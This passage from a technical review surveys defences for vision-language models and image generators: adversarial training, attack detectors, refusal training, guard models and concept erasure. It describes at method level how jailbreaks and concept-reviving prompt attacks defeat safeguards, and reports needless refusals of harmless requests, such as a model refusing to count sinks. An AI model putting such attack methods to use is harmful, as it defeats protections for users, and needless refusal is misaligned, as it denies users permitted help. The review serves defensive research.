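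Much of that movement was toward the vectors of the clean original, but noise removed only part of the damage. The average cosine similarity between the attacked picture's vectors and the clean ones was 0.53 without noise and rose to 0.71 with enough noise. This narrowed the angle between them from about 58 degrees to 45.

Even this partial recovery improved the output. Adding noise raised LLaVA's scores under the ensemble attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and largely preserved its performance on clean inputs. The attackers in this test knew that the defender would add noise and averaged their attack over noisy copies. Malik and colleagues caution that the benefit doesn't extend to attackers with full knowledge of the defence.

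The paper explains the result by where the vectors lie. The vectors of ordinary photographs occupy a broad region that the encoder learned during training, and small changes to a photograph leave its vector inside that region. The attack pushes a picture's vector outside it, where the encoder's response is fragile.

The way PGD works suggests a simpler explanation that is consistent with theirs. PGD searches for the combination of pixel values that does the most damage, so a random step away from that combination will usually do less, even though random noise is unrelated to the attack's pattern and unlikely to cancel it pixel by pixel. A clean photograph has not been optimized in this way, so noise has no such effect to weaken.

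If this is right, an attack should survive the kinds of change that the attacker included in the search. M-Attack, which uses random crops while building its pictures, fits this prediction. When Kadvil and colleagues used only crops in VALD, LLaVA's caption score under M-Attack was 0.359, no better than the 0.360 without a defence. With only blur, it was 0.707. Blur alone also beat VALD's mixture of changes against all three attacks, but an attacker can more easily prepare for a defence that relies on one kind of change.

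These checks have less to detect when the encoder is robust. In Malik and colleagues' adversarially tuned model, attacked pictures had a similarity of about 0.95 to the clean originals. Noise hardly changed that similarity, and the clean and attacked vectors moved by similar amounts. A check that looks for unstable vectors would probably miss more attacks on such a model, though the missed attacks would also do less damage.

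### Traces inside the model

VALD's first stage examines how the encoder processes the picture, without looking at an answer. Other detectors rely entirely on internal signals of this kind, so they can flag an attack before the model writes anything. But they can't determine whether the answer is true. They may flag a failed attack that led to a correct answer, and they wouldn't be expected to flag a hallucination that no attack caused.

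An early example is NEARSIDE, which Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector*, designed to detect images that draw out harmful answers. It uses the vector $E$ that the language model's last layer produces for the last token of the input. The team computed this vector for pairs of attacked and clean inputs and averaged the differences:

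$$d = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(E^i_{\text{adv}} - E^i_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

NEARSIDE uses a vector $d$, called the attacking direction, which represents how an attack typically shifts the model's internal state. For a new input, it measures how far the input's vector extends along $d$ and flags the input if this value exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the average value over the training inputs, half of them clean and half attacked.

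Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with a clean average of (1, 2) and an attacked average of (4, 6). The direction $d$ is then (3, 4), which has length 5. Along this direction, the clean average lies at (1·3 + 2·4)/5 = 2.2 and the attacked average at 7.2, so the threshold is 4.7. A new input with the vector (3, 5) lies at 5.8, which is above the threshold, so NEARSIDE flags it.

Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.1% on LLaVA and 93.5% on MiniGPT-4. A check on LLaVA took 0.14 seconds, about one-fortieth of the time the best earlier method needed. The task was probably easier than it would be in practice, because the test set included only pairs in which two other models classified the answer to the clean picture as harmless and the answer to the attacked picture as harmful. This removed failed attacks and borderline cases.

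The accuracy figures also don't show that NEARSIDE would catch false answers. The direction it uses may represent a shift from refusing a harmful request to complying with it. A picture altered to make the model describe horses as a giraffe causes no such shift. A defender could compute a new direction from pairs of true and false captions, but captions can be false in many ways, and a single direction may not cover them all.

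Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector uses more signals. It leaves CLIP unchanged and compares the picture's CLIP vector with the text vectors of a fixed set of general prompts, grouped into seven broad categories. It summarises the resulting list of similarities, called the picture's response profile, in 43 numbers. A small neural network trained on clean and attacked pictures turns these numbers into a score.

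Most of the 43 numbers describe how strongly the picture matches each category and how much the matches vary within it. Others measure whether related prompts get similar responses. A picture that matches "horse" well should also match "pony" fairly well. The detector links each prompt to its nearest neighbours in meaning and computes

$$E_G = \sum_{(i,j)} A_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)^2$$

where the sum runs over linked pairs, $s_i$ is the picture's similarity to prompt $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. With a link strength of 1, similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 add 0.0004 to the total, while 0.30 and 0.10 add 0.04, a hundred times as much. Two further numbers, the residuals, show how far the strongest categories depart from what is normal for clean pictures. Another two, the stability measures, show how much the response changes when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted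 in contrast.

The team tested how much each group of numbers contributes, using CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD. The last column gives the share of attacked images that the detector caught when it flagged 5% of clean images.

| Signals used | AUC | Attacked pictures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 94.7% | 74.1% |
| Categories and residuals | 95.3% | 76.5% |
| Categories and related prompts | 96.7% | 84.0% |
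| Categories and stability | 97.8% | 88.3% |
| All | 98.7% | 92.9% |

The two stability numbers added more than either of the other groups, which is further evidence that attacked pictures respond unusually strongly to small changes. Computing them requires the encoder to process three extra copies of the picture, which raises the time per picture from about 13 to 29 milliseconds. This is still far less time than a VLM takes to write an extra caption.

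After training only on PGD pictures, the detector also had an AUC of at least 90% against four other attacks, across three image sets and three encoders. One of those attacks bends the picture slightly instead of changing pixel values directly, so the detector has learned more than the pattern of PGD's noise.

All of these tests used CLIP as a classifier. LLaVA contains the same kind of encoder, so a defender could place the detector in front of it, but the results might not carry over. Response profiles depend on CLIP's summary vector, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. An attack through LLaVA could corrupt the patch vectors while disturbing the summary vector less. Running the detector on pictures from the ensemble attack on LLaVA would show how much this affects detection.

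## How can harmful text be prevented without making the model refuse too much?

A detector can usually recognise harmful text from the words alone. A false caption can look innocent, so the detector has to compare it with the picture or search for traces of an attack. Developers can train the model to refuse to write harmful text, or have a second model block it, but either approach can also block harmless requests.

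### Why an image weakens safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests using mostly written examples. A VLM built on such a model also receives image vectors, which that training never included, so it may comply with a request that the language model alone would refuse. Attackers also have finer control over images than over text, because they can change pixel values in tiny steps instead of replacing whole words.

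*Adversary-Aware DPO* (Weng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect inside LLaVA-1.5 by plotting the language model's last internal vector for each request along the two directions in which these vectors varied most. Harmful and harmless requests formed separate clusters. When an optimised image accompanied the harmful requests, their vectors moved considerably towards the harmless cluster. This suggests that the attack works partly by making the request resemble a harmless one, though a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of what the vectors contain.

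The effect of adding an image on refusals varies between models in both size and direction. The coefficients in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) imply that GPT-5's odds of giving a standard refusal to a harmful prompt were about 2.3 times as high for text alone as for text with an image. For Pixtral 12B, an open model, the odds were less than half as high for text alone.

### SafeMLLM: training against noise around the request

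Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, applied min-max training to refusals. Their method, SafeMLLM, does not alter any pictures during training. It attacks the vectors that the language model receives, in 250 rounds of two steps:

1. The inner step takes four harmful requests and places eight adjustable vectors before each request and eight after it. The front ones stand in for an adversarial image and the rear ones for adversarial text. With the model's weights fixed, 40 gradient steps adjust the vectors to make the model begin to comply.
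2. The outer step fixes the vectors and updates the projection layer and the language model, using LoRA, so that the model refuses despite them. The image encoder stays frozen.

GPT-4 Turbo supplied two short texts for each request $x$: a refusal $r$, and a compliant opening $c$ that stops before any harmful content. If $P$ stands for the adjusted vectors, the outer step minimises

$$L_{\text{def}} = -\log p(r \mid P, x) \; - \; \lambda \log \sigma\big( \log p(r \mid P, x) - \log p(c \mid P, x) \big)$$

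summed over the four requests. The inner step minimises the same expression with $r$ and $c$ exchanged.

The first term makes the refusal more likely. The second is the contrastive loss, which falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the compliant opening. It has the form of DPO's loss without a reference model. If the log-probabilities are −12 for the refusal and −10 for the opening, σ(−2) is 0.12 and the contrastive loss is 2.13. With λ = 0.1, that adds only 0.21 to a first term of 12.

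The contrastive term is small, but it matters. When Yin and colleagues removed it from both steps, an optimised image drew harmful text from the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 in 23% of cases and from InstructBLIP in 18%, compared with 0% for both under the full method. LLaVA's rate was 0% with or without the term. When the models were trained with only the contrastive term, they often produced strings of meaningless word fragments. Like DPO's loss, the term rewards only the gap between the two probabilities, so both can fall. The attack success rate alone would not have revealed this damage, because nonsense isn't harmful.

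The outer step also includes an ordinary training loss on four harmless questions about images. Without it, some of the models refused many harmless questions. When asked how many sinks were in a bathroom, one replied that it had to prioritise safety and could not provide the number. GPT-4 Turbo rated InstructBLIP-13B's answers to harmless questions 7.34 out of 10 on average with this loss and 1.97 without it. The loss made little difference to LLaVA-13B, which averaged 7.45 with it and 7.29 without it.

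Adjusting eight vectors takes much less compute than adjusting an image, which LLaVA represents with 576 vectors. On LLaVA-7B, a round took 21 seconds instead of 84, and attacks with an optimised image later succeeded 6% of the time instead of 5%. Training took around four hours on one A100 GPU.

The table gives attack success rates averaged over the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. CAT is an earlier method that adversarially trains the language model before the developer connects it to the image encoder.

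| Attack | Original models | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP (optimised image) | 64.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| VAA (optimised image) | 35.8% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GCG (optimised text) | 59.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN (optimised text) | 81.2% | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| FigStep (harmful request in the image) | 35.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench (harmful keywords in the image) | 16.5% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

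The attackers had the trained models' weights for the first four attacks, which makes these results much stronger than a test with ready-made images would be. By comparison, VLGuard, which fine-tunes a model on examples of refusals without attacking it, cut FigStep's success rate on the two LLaVA models from 43% to 1%, but ImgJP's only from 67% to 62%. Refusal examples can teach a model to recognise a familiar kind of attack and still leave it vulnerable to attacks optimised against that model.

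Some doubt remains about the near-zero figures. The ImgJP attack ran for only 100 iterations, and Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attacks succeeded far more often when they ran longer. VAA, however, ran for 5,000 iterations and succeeded once in 240 attempts. ImgJP and GCG also aim for a compliant opening, as SafeMLLM's training attack does, so the tests are weaker evidence about attacks with other goals.

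SafeMLLM raised the scores of five of the six models on MM-Vet, a set of 217 harmless questions about images. LLaVA-7B went from 32.2 to 32.5, while InstructBLIP-7B, the exception, fell from 29.8 to 29.1. Refusal training has no obvious way to improve a model's answers to such questions, so the gains probably come from the harmless examples used in training. These are from LLaVA's instruction data and may teach the other models to write fuller answers. InstructBLIP-13B's score for language generation rose from 10.4 to 26.1. However, InstructBLIP-7B's score for reading text in pictures fell from 22.6 to 13.5. Training a control model on the harmless examples alone would separate their effect from that of the refusal training.

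### Adversary-Aware DPO: attacking the preference loss

Weng and colleagues' Adversary-Aware DPO (ADPO) trains a whole VLM to prefer a refusal $y_w$ to a harmful answer $y_l$. It has little in common with the similarly named AdPO, which hardens the image encoder so that descriptions stay accurate. ADPO uses attacks at two points in this training.

The first is DPO's reference model, which the team trains adversarially and then freezes. PGD alters the image in each harmful request to make the rejected response $y_l$ as likely as possible, and training then updates the model to make the preferred response $y_w$ likely on that altered image. A second loss, weighted by α, keeps the model answering harmless questions.

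The second is the preference loss itself. The model in training sees the attacked image, while the hardened reference, $\pi_{\text{AT}}$, sees the clean one:

$$L_{\text{ADPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x + \delta)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x + \delta)}{\pi_{\text{AT}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Suppose the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −10 to the refusal and −30 to the harmful answer, while the trained model under attack assigns −14 and −20. The log-ratios are then −4 and +10. With β = 0.1, the bracket is −1.4 and the loss is 1.62. The loss would be 0.69 if the trained model responded to the attacked image exactly as the reference responds to the clean one, so training pushes it to undo the effect of the attack. The $Z$ terms cancel, as in ordinary DPO but not in AdPO, because both answers belong to the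 same pair of images.

The training data consisted of 500 harmless examples and 200 harmful image–text pairs based on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The main attack in the next table used a separately optimised image for each of 200 HarmBench requests. The text jailbreaks come from another collection. OCRBench tests reading, and LLaVA-Bench rates open-ended answers. All figures are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

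| Training | Optimised image succeeds | Text jailbreak succeeds | OCRBench | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 42.0% | 202 | 29.9 | 59.5 |
| Refusal examples | 76.0% | 27.1% | 201 | 28.6 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 33.0% | 9.6% | 198 | 28.9 | 54.4 |
| DPO, attacked inputs only | 8.5% | 9.1% | 193 | 28.9 | 51.6 |
| DPO, attacked reference only | 1.0% | 2.4% | 187 | 23.3 | 47.7 |
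| ADPO (both) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 184 | 24.2 | 48.2 |

The attacked reference model provides most of the protection and causes most of the damage. Adding attacked inputs as well changes little here, and on LLaVA-1.6 it raised the success rate of text jailbreaks from 2.4% to 8.4%. Weng and colleagues don't report how the reference model performs before the DPO stage. It might already refuse nearly everything the final model refuses, in which case the DPO stage would add very little.

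The loss of quality is larger than the slight trade-off they describe. The MM-Vet score fell by 19% on LLaVA-1.5, and the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 66.8 to 50.9 on LLaVA-1.6. Training with attacked inputs alone seems a better choice for many uses. It cut the success rate of optimised images to about a quarter of the rate under ordinary DPO, with the same MM-Vet score.

These scores don't separate refusals from answers that are merely worse. Weng and colleagues suspect that the model has become too cautious. Scores on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, are consistent with this: they rose by one point on LLaVA-1.5 and fell by one on LLaVA-1.6, perhaps because choosing a letter gives the model little opportunity to be cautious. They also measured how often the model treated harmless MM-Vet questions as harmful, but used the result to choose α. Because MM-Vet also appears in the results table,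 the reported loss in performance is probably smaller than it would be on new questions.

SafeMLLM's MM-Vet results on the same LLaVA model suggest that a drop this large is avoidable. One likely reason is that SafeMLLM's updates always include harmless examples, whereas ADPO's second-stage loss has no term for them. The two papers use different attacks and judges, so their attack success rates don't show which model is harder to jailbreak.

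### Does resistance to noise also reduce harmful text?

An encoder that resists noise should block jailbreaks that depend on noise, even if the model hasn't been trained to refuse. Malik and colleagues tested this on their robust LLaVA models, which had no jailbreak-specific training, by pairing harmful prompts with images attacked using full access to the models. They report substantially less toxic text at every attack strength.

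Hossain and Imteaj (2024) provide earlier evidence in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*. They put Sim-CLIP+, a version of their Sim-CLIP encoder, into two LLaVA models, and the table shows results for the one built on Vicuna-7B. The VisualAdv attack, which Yin and colleagues call VAA, uses images optimised to draw out toxic text. Its scores average several measures of toxicity, while the other rows give attack success rates. The HADES attack uses pictures that themselves show harmful content.

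| Attack | Ordinary CLIP | CLIP with JailGuard | FARE | Sim-CLIP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualAdv, 16/255 | 30.3% | 22.6% | 26.4% | 21.8% |
| VisualAdv, 128/255 | 37.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% | 23.4% |
| ImgJP, 16/255 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 24.0% | 19.3% |
| HADES, violence | 96.0% | 71.3% | 77.0% | 72.3% |

Hardened encoders reduce harmful text in every row, but this is weaker evidence than Malik and colleagues' test because the attackers optimised their images against other models rather than the hardened ones.

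The differences between FARE and Sim-CLIP+ are too small to justify choosing one over the other. The ImgJP test used only 25 harmful instructions, so each one accounts for four percentage points. The toxicity scores are also inconsistent, because with ordinary CLIP at 16/255, 60% of the answers counted as toxic but only 52% as having any toxic attribute.

HADES still succeeded about three times in four. This is unsurprising, since a better encoder represents a violent picture accurately but can't make the language model refuse if it never learned to.

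Hossain and Imteaj found almost no loss on clean images, with the COCO caption score falling from 118.9 to 115.3. Malik and colleagues tested a retrained copy of Sim-CLIP and got a score of 106.8, compared with 121.3 for ordinary CLIP. Noise training therefore also has a drawback, which is poorer descriptions rather than extra refusals.

### Guard models

A guard model works without changing the VLM. It can judge the user's text and image before they reach the VLM, or judge the VLM's answer afterward. The surrounding software then passes the message on, blocks it or sends it to a person. Similar classifiers check the output of image generators.

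Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a common point of comparison. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Meta made this 12-billion-parameter model by removing parts of the larger Llama 4 Scout and fine-tuning the rest for safety classification. It accepts text with or without images. It returns a label of safe or unsafe and a harm category from a standard list (*SalamahBench*, 2026).

Newer guard models differ in the inputs they accept and how they classify content. GuardReasoner-VL, trained on 123,000 examples containing 631,000 reasoning steps, writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) compares several 2026 releases, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety, Shieldstral 1.0 and SingGuard, which can adapt to a developer's own policy. All three accept text and images, while Qwen3Guard accepts only text.

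When a guard checks the VLM's output, reading only text can be an advantage, because an adversarial image never reaches the guard. But a text-only guard misses harm that depends on the picture. For example, the reply "Yes, you can eat that" is harmless if the photograph shows an apple but dangerous if it shows a poisonous mushroom.

*SingGuard* (2026) reports average F1 scores across eight image-and-text benchmarks of 0.91 for the 8-billion-parameter SingGuard, 0.83 for GPT-5.1 used as a guard, and 0.41 for Llama Guard 3 Vision, a predecessor of Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.07 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another, so a single accuracy figure for a guard means little. These are the SingGuard developers' own figures. They also warn that guards trained on the usual jailbreak templates now score near the maximum on the jailbreak benchmarks, so a high average may hide overfitting.

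A guard that flags too much can also get a high F1. If 90% of the cases in a test are harmful, a guard that flags everything has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95.

*Omni-UBench* (2026) tested for this fault independently. It replaced the harmful content in its test cases with meaningless filler and checked whether the guards still flagged them. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a general model used as a guard, flagged 87% of these harmless inputs on average, and MultiGuard, a dedicated guard, flagged 77%. Larger general models did better but still raised false alarms. Qwen3-Omni-30B, for example, flagged 19% of the harmless inputs that combined text and an image.

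Another part of the benchmark used harmless questions phrased like jailbreak prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 37% of them and MiMo-V2.5 flagged 15%, and visual inputs caused most of these false flags. Ordinary users rarely write like this, so the rates in a real service should be much lower.

Comparisons between guards also depend on each guard's decision threshold. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) ran most of the guards it compares, including Llama Guard 4, in a common setup, which removes many differences between papers. But it also uses a separate threshold for each benchmark to turn a continuous risk score into a verdict. A deployed guard has to use one threshold for whatever kind of request comes next.

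A guard suits a company that runs its own service, because the company can replace it in a day, adjust it to a new policy and leave the VLM's answers intact. If the company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the guard. Only the protection from training stays with the model, and further fine-tuning may remove it. Yin and colleagues, like Weng and colleagues, compared their methods only with other kinds of training, so their results don't show whether a guard would have done as well.

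A service can use both training and a guard model. If training let 5% of attacks through and the guard missed 10% of the harmful answers, 0.5% of attacks would get past both, assuming independent failures. The real share would probably be higher, because the two models are likely to misclassify the same requests as harmless.

### Counting the refusals

Tests such as MM-Vet can miss needless refusals because they contain few requests that sound dangerous. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) looked for such refusals in eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and LLaVA-1.5. It compared refusals of harmless prompts when they were sent as text alone and when they were sent with a blank image. The prompts were 100 neutral instructions and two further sets that sounded more sensitive.

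With the blank image, the models refused far more of the harmless requests that sounded toxic, but no more of the neutral instructions. The paper interprets this as a shift in the models' threshold for refusing rather than a general increase in caution. A defence that shifted the threshold in the same way could keep its MM-Vet score while refusing far more questions about medicines, crime or weapons in films. The published tests of SafeMLLM and ADPO do not rule this out.

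*DUAL-Bench* (2025) measures needless refusals and safety together. The user always asks the model to describe an image containing a written instruction, which is either harmful or harmless, such as how to make a cake. The benchmark also alters the image slightly to see whether the model's behaviour stays the same. This design suits VLMs well because the text prompt doesn't reveal whether the instruction is harmful. But the paper defines its harmless instructions as entirely safe, so a model that refuses only borderline requests could pass.

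Developers of commercial models seem to have moved towards fewer refusals. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially fewer standard refusals to harmful prompts than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The count alone doesn't show whether the newer models were less safe, since a model can also decline in its own words or give a harmless partial answer.

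The acceptable number of needless refusals depends on how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 2,000 are harmless but sound sensitive and 100 are jailbreak attempts. If safety training raises refusals of the sensitive-sounding requests from 10% to 30%, the service refuses 400 more harmless requests. If the training also cuts successful jailbreaks from 60 to 5, the service refuses about seven more harmless requests for every harmful answer it prevents. That may be acceptable for a homework app, but probably not for a tool that nurses use to ask about overdoses.

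## How are models that generate pictures defended?

Most picture generators can't refuse a harmful request in words, as a language model can, and they draw something whatever the prompt. Developers therefore try to remove the generator's ability to draw certain things, or have another model inspect each picture before the user sees it.

Most research on removal uses diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and a network called the denoiser learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts part of it and repeats this dozens of times. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide each prediction. Stable Diffusion, the usual test model, works on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

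Some newer models generate both text and pictures in one network. They may predict picture tokens one at a time or pass their internal vectors to a diffusion decoder. These models can refuse in text before generating a picture, so refusal training applies to them. Methods that change how a denoiser predicts noise don't carry over directly to models that generate pictures token by token. *Obliviate* (2026) is an attempt to remove concepts from such models.

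### Why erased content comes back

Concept erasure changes a trained generator so that it no longer draws a chosen thing, such as nudity, a painter's style or a celebrity's face. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a 2023 method on which many later ones build, retrains the denoiser. Let $n_\theta(x_t \mid c)$ be the noise that a model with weights θ predicts in the noisy picture $x_t$ for the prompt $c$, and let $n_0$ be the original model's prediction. ESD teaches the model to answer the unwanted prompt $c_e$ with

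$$n_0(x_t \mid \varnothing) - \eta\,\big(n_0(x_t \mid c_e) - n_0(x_t \mid \varnothing)\big)$$

where ∅ is an empty prompt and η sets the strength. The bracket is the effect of the prompt. Suppose that at one point in the picture the original model predicts 2 without a prompt and 5 with "nudity". The effect is +3, so with η = 1 the retrained model learns to predict −1. The word now steers the picture away from nudity.

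Erasing a concept changes the model's response to a word, but other words can lead to the same picture. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) erased "nudity" with ESD and found that the model's predictions moved a good deal for "naked" but only slightly for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". Context can also bring back an erased concept. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) found that after developers had erased "horse", models could still draw one for a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack.

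Attackers can search for such prompts automatically. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for changes to a prompt's wording that make the model generate the erased concept again. CCE (Circumventing Concept Erasure) learns a vector for an invented word from pictures of the concept. It has more freedom, because the vector doesn't have to match any real word. But someone using a generator through a website can only type words, so CCE mainly threatens models whose weights are public.

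### Training against the prompts that revive a concept

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, put this search inside the training loop. Their method, AdvUnlearn, follows the same two steps as adversarial training against altered images, but the attack alters the prompt instead.

The inner step holds the model fixed and looks for a prompt that makes it predict what the original model would have predicted for the unwanted concept:

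$$c^* = \arg\min_{c'} \big\| n_\theta(x_t \mid c') - n_0(x_t \mid c_e) \big\|^2$$

It takes 30 gradient steps on the vector of one extra token placed before the prompt. The outer step then erases $c^*$ as ESD would erase the original word, while a retention term keeps ordinary pictures as they were:

$$L = L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \big\| n_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde c) - n_0(x_t \mid \tilde c) \big\|^2$$

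Here $\tilde c$ is a harmless prompt, such as "a photo of" followed by an everyday object. The team used 243 such prompts, after a language model had removed any related to the erased concept.

Researchers usually report picture quality with two numbers. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image classifier turns every picture into a vector, and FID compares the mean μ and the spread Σ of the two sets of vectors:

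$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

If the vectors had a single entry, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for real pictures and 6 and 3 for generated ones, the FID would be (5 − 6)² + (2 − 3)² = 2. A lower FID is better. FID doesn't take the prompts into account, so a model that drew beautiful pictures of the wrong things could score well. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match their prompts by averaging the cosine between each picture's CLIP vector and that of its prompt, so higher is better.

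Zhang and colleagues used several methods to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attacked each resulting model with UnlearnDiffAtk. The attack succeeded on every test prompt against the original model.

| Version | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD on the denoiser | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| Adversarial training of the denoiser, no retention term | 43.5% | 26.5 |
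| Adversarial training of the denoiser, with retention term | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| ESD on the text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn (text encoder, with retention term) | 21.1% | 19.3 |

On the denoiser, the retention term restored most of the picture quality but removed more than two thirds of adversarial training's gain over ESD. Training the text encoder instead worked much better. With plain ESD on the text encoder, the model almost never generated nudity, but its other pictures were poor.

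AdvUnlearn lowered the model's CLIP score from 0.311 to 0.290. This loss is larger than it looks because CLIP scores fall in a narrow range. In a separate test on erasing churches, a method that ruined the model's pictures, with an FID of 68, still scored 0.277.

A developer can also reuse the retrained text encoder in a related generator. The encoder cut attack success from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper, a less similar model. Training takes 1,000 updates of about 79 seconds each, or about 22 hours on one GPU. Using a single attack step per update shortens this to about three and a half hours, but attack success rises to 28.9%. *R.A.C.E* (2024), an adversarial method from the same month, similarly saves time by searching for the reviving vector within one denoising step.

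AdvUnlearn was trained against an extra token in the prompt but remained vulnerable to CCE, which uses an invented word. CCE brought back nudity in 39.4% of cases and churches in 36%, compared with 6% for churches under UnlearnDiffAtk.

### Search first, erase once

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, blame this gap on the way earlier methods combine the two steps. A model that has to keep unlearning new prompts while preserving everything else ends up doing one of them poorly. Their method uses adversarial training only to collect dangerous prompts, and throws away the model it produces:

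1. Starting from the original model, training erases the concept. The search then learns a new word vector that makes the erased model draw the concept again, using pictures that the original model drew beforehand. Erasure and search alternate for several rounds, and each round adds a vector to the collection.
2. Training returns to the original model and erases the concept once, steering away from the whole collection and towards "anchor" concepts that the model should keep.

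The search in STEREO's first stage is close to CCE, so STEREO should do well against that attack. *BARRIER* (2026) repeats STEREO's test setup for nudity and reports that CCE succeeded on 66.3% of attempts against AdvUnlearn and 4.2% against STEREO. AdvUnlearn had an FID of 15.8 and STEREO 15.7, compared with 14.1 for the original model. STEREO therefore seems to be more robust than AdvUnlearn without a further loss of image quality, at least by this measure.

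Other tests found damage that FID had not shown. *SuMa* (2025) reports that STEREO withstands CCE but reduces image quality. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), STEREO's accuracy on unrelated concepts fell to about 52%, compared with 81.1% for that paper's own method. FID is an average over thousands of everyday scenes, so a model can lose quite a few concepts before the score changes much.

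### Is some damage unavoidable?

Wang and colleagues (not the team that hardened LLaVA) argue that it is. They recorded the internal vectors that prompts for different objects produce in the denoiser and measured the overlap κ, the share of the target's vectors that lie close to those of a neighbouring concept. The overlap was 0.89 for "dog", whose neighbours include "puppy" and "labrador", and 0.27 for "castle".

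Their theorem sets a minimum for the side effects of erasure. If the erased model may draw the target with probability at most $p$ for any prompt, then the internal vectors of other concepts must move by an average of at least

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-p)}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how fast the content of the picture can change as the vectors move. The idea is that a prompt that used to produce dogs has to end up somewhere else, and prompts for puppies that share the same region get dragged along. For the same $p$ and $L$, erasing "dog" must disturb other concepts at least 3.3 times as much as the minimum for "castle".

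The proof is less worrying than the paper's title suggests. It shows that vectors must move, but a puppy prompt whose vector has moved might still produce a good picture of a puppy. $L$ also stands for the behaviour of the whole network, and if it is large, the minimum is close to zero. The experiment does support the claim, since none of the thirteen erasure methods combined strong erasure with well-preserved neighbours. STEREO leaked the target through indirect prompts only 3.5% of the time, but its score for preserving neighbours averaged 18.0, with 32.0 for castle and 1.8 for dog. SEOT, which changes the prompt's vectors while the model runs, scored 85.1 on neighbours but leaked 24.5% of the time.

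These were all objects, but nudity presumably has neighbours too, such as swimmers, classical sculpture and medical drawings. A developer who erases nudity should test prompts for those directly, because neither FID nor the CLIP score on everyday captions would reveal damage to them.

### The strongest erasers of 2026

AEGIS keeps adversarial training but chooses a better direction to erase in, by searching for a vector near the centre of the whole family of related words. It also replaces retention prompts with a comparison between each erasing update and the direction in which the weights have already drifted from their original values. If the update would move the weights further in that direction, AEGIS removes some or all of that part of the update and keeps the rest.

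On nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS in 8.5% of cases, and P4D, another prompt attack, succeeded in 12.1%. AEGIS had an FID of 17.4, compared with 16.7 for the original model, and a CLIP score of 0.303, compared with 0.311. It balances robustness and image quality better than AdvUnlearn. However, Li and colleagues list AdvUnlearn with an attack success rate of 64.8%, which belongs to its weaker denoiser version, next to the FID of its text-encoder version. The attack success rate against AdvUnlearn's main version was 21.1%, so AEGIS still improves on it, but by much less than their table indicates.

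In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop adversarial prompts. They argue that methods such as STEREO break the link between words and a picture but leave the model able to draw it. They demonstrate this with TINA+, a text-free attack by an overlapping team. TINA+ searches for a way to recover the picture through the denoiser alone.

VisualErase trains on pairs of pictures. For nudity, it uses 109 pictures, each with an edited copy in which the person wears clothes. Training adds noise to the original and teaches the model to predict whatever noise would leave the clothed copy after subtraction:

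$$n_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t\, z_{\text{clothed}}}{\sigma_t}$$

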